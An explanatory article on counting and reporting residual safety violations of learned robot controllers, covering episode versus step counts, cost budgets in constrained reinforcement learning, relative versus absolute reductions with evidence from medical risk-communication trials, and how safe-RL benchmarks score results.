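# Reporting the Safety Violations That Remain in Evaluations of Learned Controllers

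## How violations by a learned controller are counted

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that chooses the actions of a physical or simulated system and is trained rather than programmed by hand. Many times a second, it receives sensor readings and outputs a command, such as a wheel speed, joint angle or valve setting. Engineers train these networks by imitation of recorded behaviour or by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and is adjusted towards those that earn more of a numerical reward. Learned controllers now operate legged robots, drones, cars and industrial plant.

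Nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will keep a robot away from people, so developers run the controller many times, in simulation or on hardware, and count how often it breaks a stated safety limit. Papers and companies often summarize these counts as a percentage reduction in violations compared with another controller. How useful that percentage is depends first on what the developers counted.

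### One log, three counts

In an invented example, a warehouse robot fetches bins in a hall with a keep-out zone, a strip of floor where people work. Its developers run 1,000 episodes. An episode is one run from a fresh start to its end, and here each lasts 100 seconds. The controller picks an action ten times a second, and each decision is a step, so an episode has 1,000 steps and the whole evaluation has a million, or just under 28 hours of driving. At every step the log records whether the robot is inside the zone.

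The developers test three controllers. U is unconstrained and was trained without taking the zone into account. T is constrained and carefully tuned. N is the new controller they want to propose. U enters the zone in 400 episodes, T in 25 and N in 20.

Those counts are by episode, but violations can be counted in other ways from the same log. Suppose that in one of N's episodes the robot crosses the line, stays inside for 15 steps, backs out, and three steps later crosses again for 9 steps. This counts as one violating episode, two entries into the zone, or 24 violating steps. Suppose also that the full logs give the following totals.

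| Controller | Episodes with a violation (of 1,000) | Entries into the zone | Steps inside the zone (of 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 400 | 600 | 12,000 |
| T | 25 | 30 | 300 |
| N | 20 | 50 | 600 |

N is the safest of the three by episode count, but T is the safest by entry or step count. N enters the zone two-thirds more often than T and spends twice as long there. All three counts are correct. The episode count is useful for finding out how many runs go badly, and the step count for finding out how long workers share the floor with a moving robot. A reader who gets only the episode count cannot work out the other two and would have no reason to suspect that the ranking changes.

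In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. They call a step with contact a collision step, and an unbroken run of such steps a collision event. They added a guard that blocks forward moves likely to end in a collision. For one agent, with the simulator set so that robots cannot slide along walls, collision steps fell from 299.8 to 6.3 per episode, while collision events rose from 3.63 to 5.78. The guard had broken up long pushes against a wall into several short touches. Pham and colleagues advise reporting steps and events together, which seems sensible.

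Counting entries also requires a rule for when one entry ends and the next begins. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated city in which a patch of oil or water counts once while the agent is on it and cannot count again until the agent has moved 4.5 metres away. Under such a rule, N's two crossings three steps apart would count as a single entry. In the same benchmark, a collision with a vehicle ends the episode, so no episode can contain more than one.

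A standard automatic monitor for a robot-arm rule such as "hold the object stably until release" enters a failed state at the first breach and stays there. It can record that a grasp slipped, but not that it slipped again or for how long. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore resets the monitor once the robot has recovered. It also divides both the number of violations and the number of steps in violation by the number of occasions on which the rule applied, because otherwise an arm that seldom picks anything up would look very safe.

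The number of violating steps depends on how long each step lasts. Two seconds inside the keep-out zone count as 20 violating steps at ten decisions a second, but as 100 at the 50 decisions a second of the humanoid robot in Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The method of detection affects the count at least as much. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot fails to move, so it can miss a robot that scrapes along a wall while still moving. Pham and colleagues found that this method reported no collision in between 78% and 88% of the episodes in which the simulator's own flag recorded contact.

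### Cost, budget and the constrained Markov decision process

Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly uses a more general quantity, the cost, which is the number a simulator assigns to unsafe behaviour at a step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the Safety Gym test suite, where the cost is by default 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 if not. The episode cost is the sum over one episode, so with this default it is the number of violating steps. In several tasks of *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster suite, the cost grows with the distance the robot has strayed into a hazard, so an episode cost of 10 may mean ten bad steps or many more slight ones.

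The reward measures progress on the task, and its sum over an episode is the return. Researchers keep the reward separate from the cost because a robot that never leaves its charging station commits no violations but also makes no progress.

The standard formalism for combining them is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost and a cost budget, written d, and asks for a policy π that solves

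maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R(π) is the policy's expected return and J_C(π) is its expected episode cost, where each expectation is an average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected episode cost stays within the budget.

The budget is often 25. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use that budget for every task they test, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At a cost of 1 per violating step, it lets a controller spend 2.5% of a full-length episode in violation. For the warehouse robot, this is 2.5 seconds in the keep-out zone in every 100-second run, which is generous. Controller U has 12,000 violating steps in 1,000 episodes, an average episode cost of 12. This is less than half the budget, so the controller satisfies the constraint even though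 it drives into the zone in two out of five runs and was trained without regard to the zone.

The time covered by 25 violating steps also depends on the simulated body. The bodies in CRAX include a sphere that acts every 0.008 seconds and a four-legged "ant" that acts every 0.05 seconds, so 25 violating steps last 0.2 seconds for the sphere and 1.25 seconds for the ant.

Even so, the field settled on expected cost for a practical reason. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, points out that expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return. Methods that learn to increase return can therefore also learn to limit cost, with little new theory.

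### What "safe" means under other constraints

The survey by Wachi and colleagues sets out seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. The table lists four of them to show how widely the meaning of "safe" varies. In it, c_t is the cost at step t, E is an expected value and P is a probability.

| Constraint | Condition | A "safe" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[sum of c_t] ≤ d | keeps to the budget on average over episodes |
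| Chance | P(any violation in the episode) ≤ δ | finishes all but a fraction δ of episodes with no violation |
| Per-step | E[c_t] ≤ ξ at every t | keeps the expected cost low at each moment of the run |
| Almost-sure | P(sum of c_t ≤ d) = 1 | keeps to the budget in every episode, with probability one |

A per-step constraint stops a controller from incurring all its permitted cost at one point in the run. It also has an almost-sure form, P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step. If costs are either 0 or 1 and ξ is below 1, this form forbids any violation.

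The warehouse controllers' results depend on the definition. With a chance constraint of δ = 5%, U fails at 40%, while T and N pass on their observed rates of 2.5% and 2%. Under an almost-sure budget of 25 violating steps, U and N fail because each averages 30 in its bad episodes, so at least one episode must exceed the budget. T averages 12 and might pass, but no finite number of runs can establish that it stays within the budget with probability one. If the rule is that the robot must never enter the zone, all three fail.

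*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference between an average and a guarantee with a toy task. The action "left" earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while "right" does neither. With an almost-sure limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage of 5. With an expected limit of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. The average damage is again 5, but these probabilities imply that about one episode in seven ends with damage above 10.

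An expected-cost constraint can stand in for a chance constraint, but only with a much smaller budget than usual. The probability of any violation in an episode is never greater than the expected number of violating steps, so holding that number to 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain a violation. This is one five-hundredth of the usual budget, d = 25, which gives no useful bound because a probability can never exceed 1.

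A low share of episodes with violations does not guarantee a low average number of violating steps either. N violates the limit in only 2% of episodes but averages 0.6 violating steps per episode, twelve times the 0.05 that would have guaranteed violations in at most 5% of episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove in general that bounding the average bounds the share, but not the reverse. Training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they trained on a cumulative cost and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. That seems a sensible compromise, provided that readers know which quantity they are looking at.

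### Training methods, and violations before and after training

A few methods recur in this literature. Unconstrained proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves the expected return in small updates and ignores cost. Lagrangian methods, of which PPO-Lagrangian is the best known, subtract a weighted cost from the objective and raise the weight while the cost exceeds its budget. At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) searches for the best small change that keeps the estimated cost within the budget. A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state.

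The summary table of Wachi and colleagues lists no theoretical guarantee of safety for PPO-Lagrangian or CPO, either during training or after convergence. A finished controller may violate the constraints it was trained to satisfy. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that robots with constrained policies still need protection at run time.

A controller breaks limits during training that it may respect once trained, because it has to find out which actions are unsafe. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend two measurements: the average episode cost of the final policy, and the cost rate over all of training, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. The cost rate matters a great deal when a real machine does the learning, because the violations then happen in the real world. It matters much less for work like that of Mestres and colleagues, who trained in simulation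 and moved the finished policies to a humanoid and a small drone.

Measurements of violations during training and at the end of training can disagree. CRAX's developers tracked four constrained methods through training on a task in which a simulated humanoid runs under a speed limit. Three of the methods went over the budget during training, one of them by more than the whole budget on average, but all four finished within it. A table of final results would not show which methods had gone over the budget earlier.

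Finally, each training run begins from a random starting point, the seed, so two seeds give two different controllers with different violation rates. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds each. Averaged over tasks, and over reward and cost, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They used ten seeds for their main results and tested each final policy over 128 episodes. More test episodes give a more precise estimate of how one controller behaves, but learning what a training method tends to produce requires more seeds. The warehouse counts come from finished controllers with one seed each, so they describe U, T and N as three particular networks and would be weak evidence about the methods that trained them.

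## What a percentage reduction says and leaves out

Suppose the warehouse developers announce that N cuts violating episodes by 95%. That is true relative to the unconstrained U, which had violations in 400 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 20 for N. Relative to the tuned T, which had violations in 25, the reduction is 20%. N drives into the keep-out zone in 20 of 1,000 episodes whichever baseline the developers use.

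### Three quantities from two rates

The baseline's violation rate is p_b, and the new controller's is p_n. Both are shares of episodes here, but the formulas also work for entries per hour or shares of time.

relative reduction = 1 − p_n / p_b

absolute difference = p_b − p_n

residual rate = p_n

| Comparison | Baseline rate | Relative reduction | Absolute difference | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
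| N against U | 40% | 95% | 38 percentage points | 2% |
| N against T | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5 percentage points | 2% |

Rearranging the first formula gives p_n = (1 − relative reduction) × p_b. A 95% reduction means only that the new rate is one-twentieth of the baseline rate. If the baseline controller violates the limit in every episode, the new one still violates it in 5% of episodes. If the baseline violates it in one episode in 1,000, the new one does so in one in 20,000. *Ratio measures in leading medical journals* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2006) makes the same point about a drug that halves the risk of death, which may have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 0.0004% to 0.0002%. A reader who also knows the baseline rate can calculate the new rate and the absolute reduction, so the baseline rate is the important figure to include.

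Readers cannot work out the residual rate from the absolute difference either. A reduction of five violating episodes per 1,000 could be a fall from 25 to 20 or from 5 to 0.

Medical researchers often report the reciprocal of the absolute difference, called the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a treatment for one more of them to avoid the bad outcome. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review from Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, describes an osteoporosis drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50%, the absolute difference is 5 percentage points, and 20 people must take the drug to prevent one fracture. For a controller, the equivalent is the number of episodes to run with N in place of the baseline to avoid one violating episode. That number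 is between two and three when the baseline is U, and 200, or about five and a half hours of driving, when it is T. A warehouse operator who already runs T and is considering paying for N would probably learn more from the 200 than from either percentage.

The expected number of violating episodes in service is a controller's residual rate multiplied by the exposure, the amount of operation over which violations can occur. A robot that works round the clock completes 864 episodes of 100 seconds a day. At N's rate of 2%, about 17 of them would include a violation, compared with about 22 for T and 346 for U. A site with 50 robots running N would see 864 violating episodes a day. N also averages 0.6 violating steps per episode, which comes to 52 seconds a day inside the zone for each robot. These estimates assume that the working hall resembles the test hall, which is a large assumption, but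 a reader who has only the 95% reduction cannot make them.

Relative figures also depend on whether the writer counts failures or successes. In relative terms, going from T to N lowers the share of violating episodes by 20% (from 2.5% to 2%) and raises the share of clean episodes by about 0.5% (from 97.5% to 98%). The absolute difference is half a percentage point in both cases.

Finally, percentage reductions can make large improvements look small when they are close to 100%. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% reduction adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine-tenths of the violations that remained.

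### How readers judge the same effect in different forms

The information that a 95% reduction leaves out would matter little if readers automatically asked what it was 95% of. Medical researchers have tested whether readers do this, usually by describing the same treatment effect in different ways to randomly chosen groups.

The Cochrane review pooled 35 such studies. It reported standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average answers by the spread of the answers, so 0.5 is half a standard deviation. Compared with people who saw an absolute reduction, those who saw a relative reduction judged the effect to be larger (0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.79) and were more willing to adopt the treatment (0.66, from 0.51 to 0.81). The two groups' understanding was about equal (0.02). The result for willingness is much more certain than the result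 for perceived size, and it held when the reviewers kept only the high-quality comparisons. They found no difference between health professionals and the public. They also warned that no study had measured what people did afterwards, only what they said on a questionnaire.

*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports one of the larger trials, in which 2,978 online volunteers were asked to imagine that a doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower cholesterol. The pills cut the ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%, a relative reduction of 30%. Each volunteer saw this effect in one of six forms. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% chose the pills. Between 51% and 56% chose them with each of the five absolute forms, which included the number needed to treat and plain counts of people.

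Neither choice is wrong, since people differ in how much they mind taking a daily pill. Carling and colleagues therefore asked the volunteers beforehand how much they minded heart disease, the cost of the pills and having to take them. In their statistical model, the wording made about as much difference as these priorities did. The model predicts that someone with fairly little to gain, judged by their own priorities (at the lower quartile of the scale), would accept the pills 66% of the time after seeing the relative figure. Someone with much more to gain (at the upper quartile) would accept them 63% of the time after seeing an absolute figure.

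The way a risk reduction is described affects doctors' judgments too. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years. Only 18% said so when told the drug would raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second description replaces a relative figure with an absolute one and also replaces deaths with survival, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of the relative form alone. But robotics papers can differ in much the same way, since one may report the fall in collisions and another the rise in collision-free runs.

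A trial in Geneva separated the effect of switching from survival to mortality from the effect of switching from absolute to relative figures. *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* describes a survey of 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recent hospital patients about an invented drug that had better survival than the old one but more side effects. The survey presented the survival benefit in four ways: survival of 96% against 94%, mortality of 4% against 6%, mortality lower by a third, or all three together. According to the American College of Physicians' summary, *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), doctors and patients showed similar bias, and the combined version led to the most accurate decisions. The researchers seem to have judged accuracy against the combined version, so its accuracy is partly built into the design.

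The Cochrane reviewers found no studies of policy makers, but Fahey et al. had questioned people in similar roles. They sent 182 members of English health authorities the same results for a breast-screening programme and a heart rehabilitation programme in four forms, and asked how willing they would be to fund each. The members gave significantly higher scores to results presented as relative reductions than to any other form. The gap was wider for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. This should worry readers of safety claims, because the violations that matter most are usually rare, and a large relative reduction in a rare event can be a tiny absolute one.

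Relative figures can also exaggerate a product's harms. Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004), in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*, told a random sample of 952 adults in Michigan about a bone drug that might raise the risk of breast cancer. Willingness to recommend the drug fell further when they gave the added risk in relative terms. A critic of N could similarly say that N doubles the time robots spend among workers compared with T. That is true by step count, but the increase is from 0.03% of the time to 0.06%.

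Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, come closest to showing how readers misread a percentage reduction. They told 101 dentists in Rio de Janeiro that 4 in 100 patients with untreated gum disease would lose several teeth. Half the dentists read that treatment would reduce this risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. The other half got the same effects as numbers of patients, with one of the four spared by treatment, or two with antibiotics. When asked how many patients in 100 would benefit, 69% of the group given percentages answered 20 or more, against 45% of the group given numbers of patients. The most common answers in the percentage group were 25 and 50, so many dentists had applied the percentage to all 100 patients and ignored the baseline risk.

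Many dentists who saw absolute numbers made a different mistake. They answered 97 or 98, because they credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. A reader would make the same mistake by crediting N with all of the 98% of episodes that were free of violations, when U reached 60% without taking the zone into account. Only about three in ten dentists with absolute numbers, and a quarter of those with relative ones, answered both questions correctly. The trial also departs from the general pattern, because the dentists with absolute numbers rated the treatment as more effective and the two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to recommend antibiotics.

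These experiments tested patients, doctors, dentists and officials, not engineers. Engineers handle ratios every day and may do better, but it would be unwise to rely on their expertise, because doctors did no better than patients and adjusting for skill with numbers changed little in the statin trial.

### What medical journals print

Several surveys have checked how often medical papers include the figures readers need. In *Reporting Number Needed to Treat and Absolute Risk Reduction* (2002), Nuovo, Melnikow and Chang reviewed every issue of five leading journals from four of the years between 1989 and 1998. They found 359 randomised trials with a significant effect on a yes-or-no or survival outcome. Only 18 stated the absolute reduction, and 8 of those also gave the number needed to treat.

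A later review covered 875 trials published in six major journals in four of the years between 2001 and 2019. According to *Characteristics and Reporting of Number Needed to Treat*, a summary from the NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service (SPS), 28.5% of the trials gave at least one absolute reduction and 8.7% gave a number needed to treat. Only 0.9% gave a number needed to harm, the equivalent measure for side effects. Reporting seems to have improved since the earlier review, although the two reviews selected trials differently.

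Both surveys make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they fail a paper that prints the rate in each group but not the difference, which any reader can calculate. Schwartz and colleagues asked the more useful question of whether readers could find the underlying rates at all. They took 222 articles from six journals, all with designs that allowed absolute risks to be calculated, and looked for the rates behind the first ratio in each abstract. In 150 articles (68%), the abstract did not give them. Of these, 72 gave the rates elsewhere in the article and 78 did not give them at all. The reviewers could work out the rates for 49 of the 78 from other data, which left 29 articles (13% of the total) in which the reader had a ratio but no way to find the rates behind it.

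Most of these journals endorse CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. The 2010 version asked for both absolute and relative effect sizes for binary outcomes, which either happen to a patient or do not. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of that version, keeps the wording that presenting both "is recommended". The 2025 revision drops those two words. Its item 26 lists "presentation of both absolute and relative effect size" among the things to report, along with the result for each group and a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that authors should report both for a binary primary outcome, because neither gives a complete picture alone and because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect that they see only in relative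 terms.

A violating episode is a binary outcome, so the rule applies to controllers almost unchanged, but authors may not follow it. In *Adherence in leading medical journals to the CONSORT 2010 statement*, Nunan, Watts and colleagues checked 258 trials published in five leading journals in 2019 and found that 53 (20.5%) reported both the absolute and the relative effect. The share was 47% in the two journals that enforced the CONSORT checklist more strictly, and 12% to 14% in the other three. Stricter enforcement is the obvious explanation for the difference, though five journals are too few to prove it.

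*Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a 2020 review, found that only 8% of trials gave both effects with confidence intervals. It also includes a sensible argument for relaxing the rule, which is that readers have all the information they need if a paper gives the event rate in each group and either kind of effect. The same would be enough for most evaluations of controllers. A developer who reports "20 of 1,000 episodes, against 25 of 1,000 for T" has given the residual rate, the baseline and the exposure in one line, and may then add any percentage.

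### When a ratio is the better figure

Relative measures still have advantages, despite the results of the experiments on readers. One is that they show progress when rates are already low. Suppose a later version of N has a violation in one episode in 100,000, down from one in 10,000. The absolute difference is 0.009 percentage points, which most people would round to zero. But a fleet that runs ten million episodes a year would have 100 violating episodes instead of 1,000, and "90% fewer" conveys this much better than "0.009 points".

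Schwartz and colleagues discuss this objection using a drug that lowers five-year mortality from 4% to 3%. Most doctors would think that important, but many patients might dismiss a drop of one percentage point. They argue against going back to "a 25% reduction" because the same phrase describes a fall from 0.004% to 0.003%. They would rather give readers the absolute effects of many treatments, so that people learn what counts as large. Robotics has few such reference points, but stating the expected yearly number of violations for a fleet of a given size serves much the same purpose. It shows both a tenfold improvement and the violations that remain.

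The stronger argument for ratios is that they often vary less between populations. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, notes that studies comparing many trials generally find relative effects to be steadier than absolute ones across patients with different baseline risks. He re-analysed SPRINT, a trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment, and found that the risk ratio was fairly constant between low-risk and high-risk patients while the risk difference varied more. The CONSORT guidance also acknowledges that a risk difference depends on the baseline risk, which tends to change from one population to the next.

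There is a simple reason to expect this of controllers too. Suppose that violations happen only when a person crosses the robot's path, that there are e crossings per episode, and that a controller mishandles a small fraction q of them. Its violation rate is then about e × q. The ratio of two controllers' rates is (e × q_n) / (e × q_b) = q_n / q_b, which doesn't depend on the number of crossings. Hazards are often much more frequent in test halls and simulators than in real workplaces, because developers want to see failures without running the robot for a year. N's 2% violation rate in an artificially busy hall would then be a poor guide to its rate in a quiet one, but the 95% reduction might hold in both.

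Even when a ratio holds in a new setting, readers need the baseline rate there to turn it into a number of violations. Doctors can often look that rate up, because researchers have followed untreated patients for decades. Nobody has records of how often an unconstrained policy like U drives into a keep-out zone in a working warehouse, because nobody would run it in one. Simulation papers still often use such a policy as a baseline. Developers of automated cars can instead use crash records for human drivers. For N, only the comparison with T could help estimate violations in a working warehouse, provided some warehouse has already run T and kept a log.

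The ratio may also change from place to place. In PARAMEDIC2, a trial of adrenaline for cardiac arrest outside hospital, Andersen found that risk ratios differed substantially with baseline risk while risk differences were steadier, the reverse of the pattern in SPRINT.

A controller's relative reduction is likely to change between sites whenever some violations are unrelated to the hazard that the training addressed. Suppose that in 1% of episodes a sensor drops out and the robot enters the zone, whichever controller is running. In the test hall, U's 40% then consists of 39% from crossings and 1% from the sensor, and N's 2% consists of 1% from each. If both controllers move to a hall with a tenth as many crossings, U's rate falls to 3.9% + 1% = 4.9%, and N's to 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%. The relative reduction shrinks from 95% to 78%. A safety manager who applied the old 95% to U's new rate would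 expect N to have a violation in about 0.25% of episodes, but the actual rate of 1.1% is more than four times that.

Learned controllers may also behave badly in situations unlike those they trained on. If the new hall has different lighting or shelving, N's rate of mishandled crossings may rise while a simpler baseline's rate stays the same. Drug trial results are similarly less reliable for patients whom the trial excluded. The ratio is therefore useful as a first guess at a new site, but only until the site has its own counts.

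### A handheld surgical robot, with both kinds of figure

*Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2026) reports an experiment in enough detail to compare the two forms. The robot is a handheld microsurgery tool whose motors move the needle relative to the operator's hand. Its controller solves a small optimisation problem a thousand times a second to find a motion that keeps the needle out of forbidden regions. The controller is not learned, but the problem of reporting the remaining violations is the same.

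Four novices tried to hold the needle's tip on a target under a microscope while its shaft passed through a hole in a brass plate, representing the port where instruments enter an eye. The hole was about twice as wide as the needle and was outside the microscope's view. An electrical circuit detected when the shaft touched the edge, and the researchers counted any contact as a violation. Each person did two trials in each of four conditions, with 300 seconds of each trial counted. In one condition the robot was off. In another it ran an established filter that damps hand tremor but does not account for the hole. In the other two it enforced the safety constraint, either alone or with guidance towards the target.

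| Condition | Share of time in contact | Average contact per 300 seconds | Longest continuous contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 38.7% | 116 s | 95 s |
| Tremor filter | 72.0% | 216 s | 217 s |
| Safety constraint only | 0.2% | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Safety constraint and guidance | 0.3% | 0.9 s | 0.4 s |

The abstract gives the result as a reduction of "more than two orders of magnitude" and includes none of these rates. The claim is correct and held for all four people. For the full system with guidance, the rounded figures imply a 129-fold reduction against unaided hands and a 240-fold reduction against the tremor filter. The second figure is larger only because the rate was higher with the filter than with no help. Ho and colleagues suggest that the filter's lag may have spoiled the feel for contact that the novices had developed while practising unaided. Less careful reporting could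 have used the filter as the only baseline, which would have nearly doubled the headline figure without any improvement in the robot.

The residual rate is 0.3% in either comparison, or about 11 seconds of contact per hour. Contact over the eight trials totaled roughly 7 seconds, and since no single contact lasted longer than 0.4 seconds, there must have been more than a dozen. These figures are more useful to a surgeon than "two orders of magnitude", but a surgeon would also want to know how hard the needle pressed, which the circuit could not measure. The averages also leave out the longest contacts. The version without guidance spent slightly less time in contact, but its longest contact lasted longer. Ho and colleagues do not regard the two versions as meaningfully different on either measure, which seems right with four people.

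The hundredfold ratio may also not carry over to other operators. The controller has to predict where the hand will move next, and its guarantee holds only while its prediction error stays within a preset margin of 0.2 millimetres and the motors have travel left. The motors never ran out of travel in the trials with guidance, so the remaining contacts probably came from errors in prediction, tracking or calibration. A steadier hand is easier to predict, but it doesn't correct small errors in the needle's measured position.

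If an experienced surgeon would touch the edge 5% of the time unaided, the 129-fold reduction would lower that rate to about 0.04%. But if calibration errors cause most of the remaining contacts, the rate could stay near 0.3%, which would be about a 17-fold reduction.

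## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks report, and against which baseline

Most published safety figures for learned controllers come from simulated test suites rather than physical experiments. Each suite has its own rules for averaging cost and for deciding whether a controller is safe. Most suites also include ready-made training methods, which later papers use as baselines.

### How the suites turn cost into a score

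Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019, set the pattern. They measured three quantities: the average return of the final policy, its average episode cost, and the cost rate over all of training. Tasks differ widely in how much reward and cost they offer, so Ray and colleagues divided each quantity by the value that unconstrained PPO reached on the same task. For the episode cost, they first subtracted the budget:

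normalised violation = max(0, J_C(π) − d) / (J_C(PPO) − d)

A policy within the budget scores 0, and one as costly as PPO scores 1. If PPO is also within the budget, a tiny positive number replaces the denominator. One minus this score is the relative reduction in cost above the budget. Suppose the warehouse from the earlier sections has a budget of 0.5 violating steps per episode. The unconstrained U averages 12, and the new controller N averages 0.6, which is 20% over budget. N's normalised violation is 0.1 / 11.5, or about 0.009, which most readers would take for zero.

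The score also depends on how far PPO exceeds the budget. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, lists PPO's cost on 26 single-robot tasks. PPO's cost is 1.3 times the budget when a four-legged robot has to push a box, and 38 times the budget when a humanoid has to run under a speed limit. Under the 2019 formula, a controller whose cost was twice the budget would score 3.2 on the first task and 0.03 on the second.

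Ji and colleagues instead divide the average episode cost by the budget, so a score above 1 is a breach. On the warehouse budget of 0.5, the tuned controller T scores 0.6, N scores 1.2 and U scores 24. This rule is better because a reader can recover the average cost by multiplying the score by the budget, without knowing PPO's cost. They still divide the return by PPO's return.

In their discussion, however, Ji and colleagues return to relative reductions. They report that on six tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cuts cost by 98% compared with PPO and gives up 45% of the reward. This claim is correct, since PPO's average cost over the six tasks is about 30 times the budget and PPO-Lagrangian's is about half the budget. But on one of the six, a swimming robot, PPO-Lagrangian is 11% over budget. On the humanoid task, the cost of TRPO-Lagrangian, a similar algorithm, is 2.4 times the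 budget, which could still be reported as a 94% reduction.

According to Tomilin and colleagues, who developed CRAX, safe-control-gym (2022), a suite for robot control, and SafeOR-Gym (2025), a suite of operations research problems, also usually limit the expected total cost. Papers that share this constraint can still summarise their results differently. Many researchers train with the same software library, *OmniSafe*, which Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced as a common framework for dozens of algorithms. Two of the four papers in the next table used it on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) studies Lagrangian methods, and *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) introduces a new training method.

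| Paper | What the final cost averages over | Seeds | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 10 evaluation rounds | at least 3 | average cost no more than the budget |
| Spoor and colleagues | the last 5% of training | 10 | average cost no more than the budget |
| Belouadah and colleagues | the last 100 rounds of training | 5 | interquartile mean no more than the budget |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 128 episodes of the final policy | 10 | average cost below 25 |

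The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This is sensible for returns when a few runs fail for uninteresting reasons, but questionable for cost, because the discarded top quarter contains the most dangerous runs.

These tables show whether the average cost was within the budget, but not how many episodes contained a violation. An average of 25 could come from 25 violating steps in every episode or from 500 in one episode out of 20. The averages also don't show how bad the worst episodes were or how long each violation lasted, which later sections cover. The spread between seeds sometimes suggests that an average within the budget includes controllers that exceeded it. In one of Spoor and colleagues' results, a Lagrangian method on a button-pressing task has an average cost of 24.85 against a budget of 25, which counts as safe. The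 standard deviation across its ten seeds is 8.4, so some of the controllers must have been well over the budget.

A tiny difference in cost can also decide whether a method is labeled safe. In CRAX's easiest navigation task, FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update moves the policy, had the highest return (37.2) at an average cost of 25.1. That counts as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. In a shorter run with the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS averaged a cost of 24.8 and would have passed.

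Tomilin and colleagues summarise such labels in two columns. One gives the percentage of tasks on which a method was safe, and the other gives the number it won, meaning that it had the highest return among safe methods. Over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian was safe 96% of the time but won only twice. P3O, which raises a penalty while the cost is too high, won eight times but was safe only 71% of the time. The method a paper names as best could therefore depend on which column it quotes. Neither column gives the size of the breaches, but the detailed results in the appendix do.

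### Measures of violations during training

A final cost leaves out violations during training, which matter most when training happens on a real machine. The course of training matters somewhat in simulation too, because whether a Lagrangian method ends up "safe" may depend on when training stops. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes how the cost under these methods often swings above and below the budget, because the weight on cost keeps rising until the cost has fallen and then takes time to come down.

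The oldest measure is Safety Gym's cost rate, which counts all cost, including cost within the budget. CRAX's cumulative violation counts only the excess:

CumViol = 1 / (d × (T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt, from t = T₀ to t = T₁

Here C(t) is the policy's average episode cost after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0.5 means the overshoot averaged half the budget over training. Costs below the budget count as zero overshoot, so they do not cancel costs above it.

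Belouadah and colleagues divide training into epochs, which are rounds of data collection followed by an update, and use three other measures. Violation frequency is the share of epochs after the first 30% of training in which the average cost is over budget. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a breach until the cost is back within budget. Reward preservation is how much of the return a method keeps while it recovers, which matters because a robot can recover very quickly by stopping.

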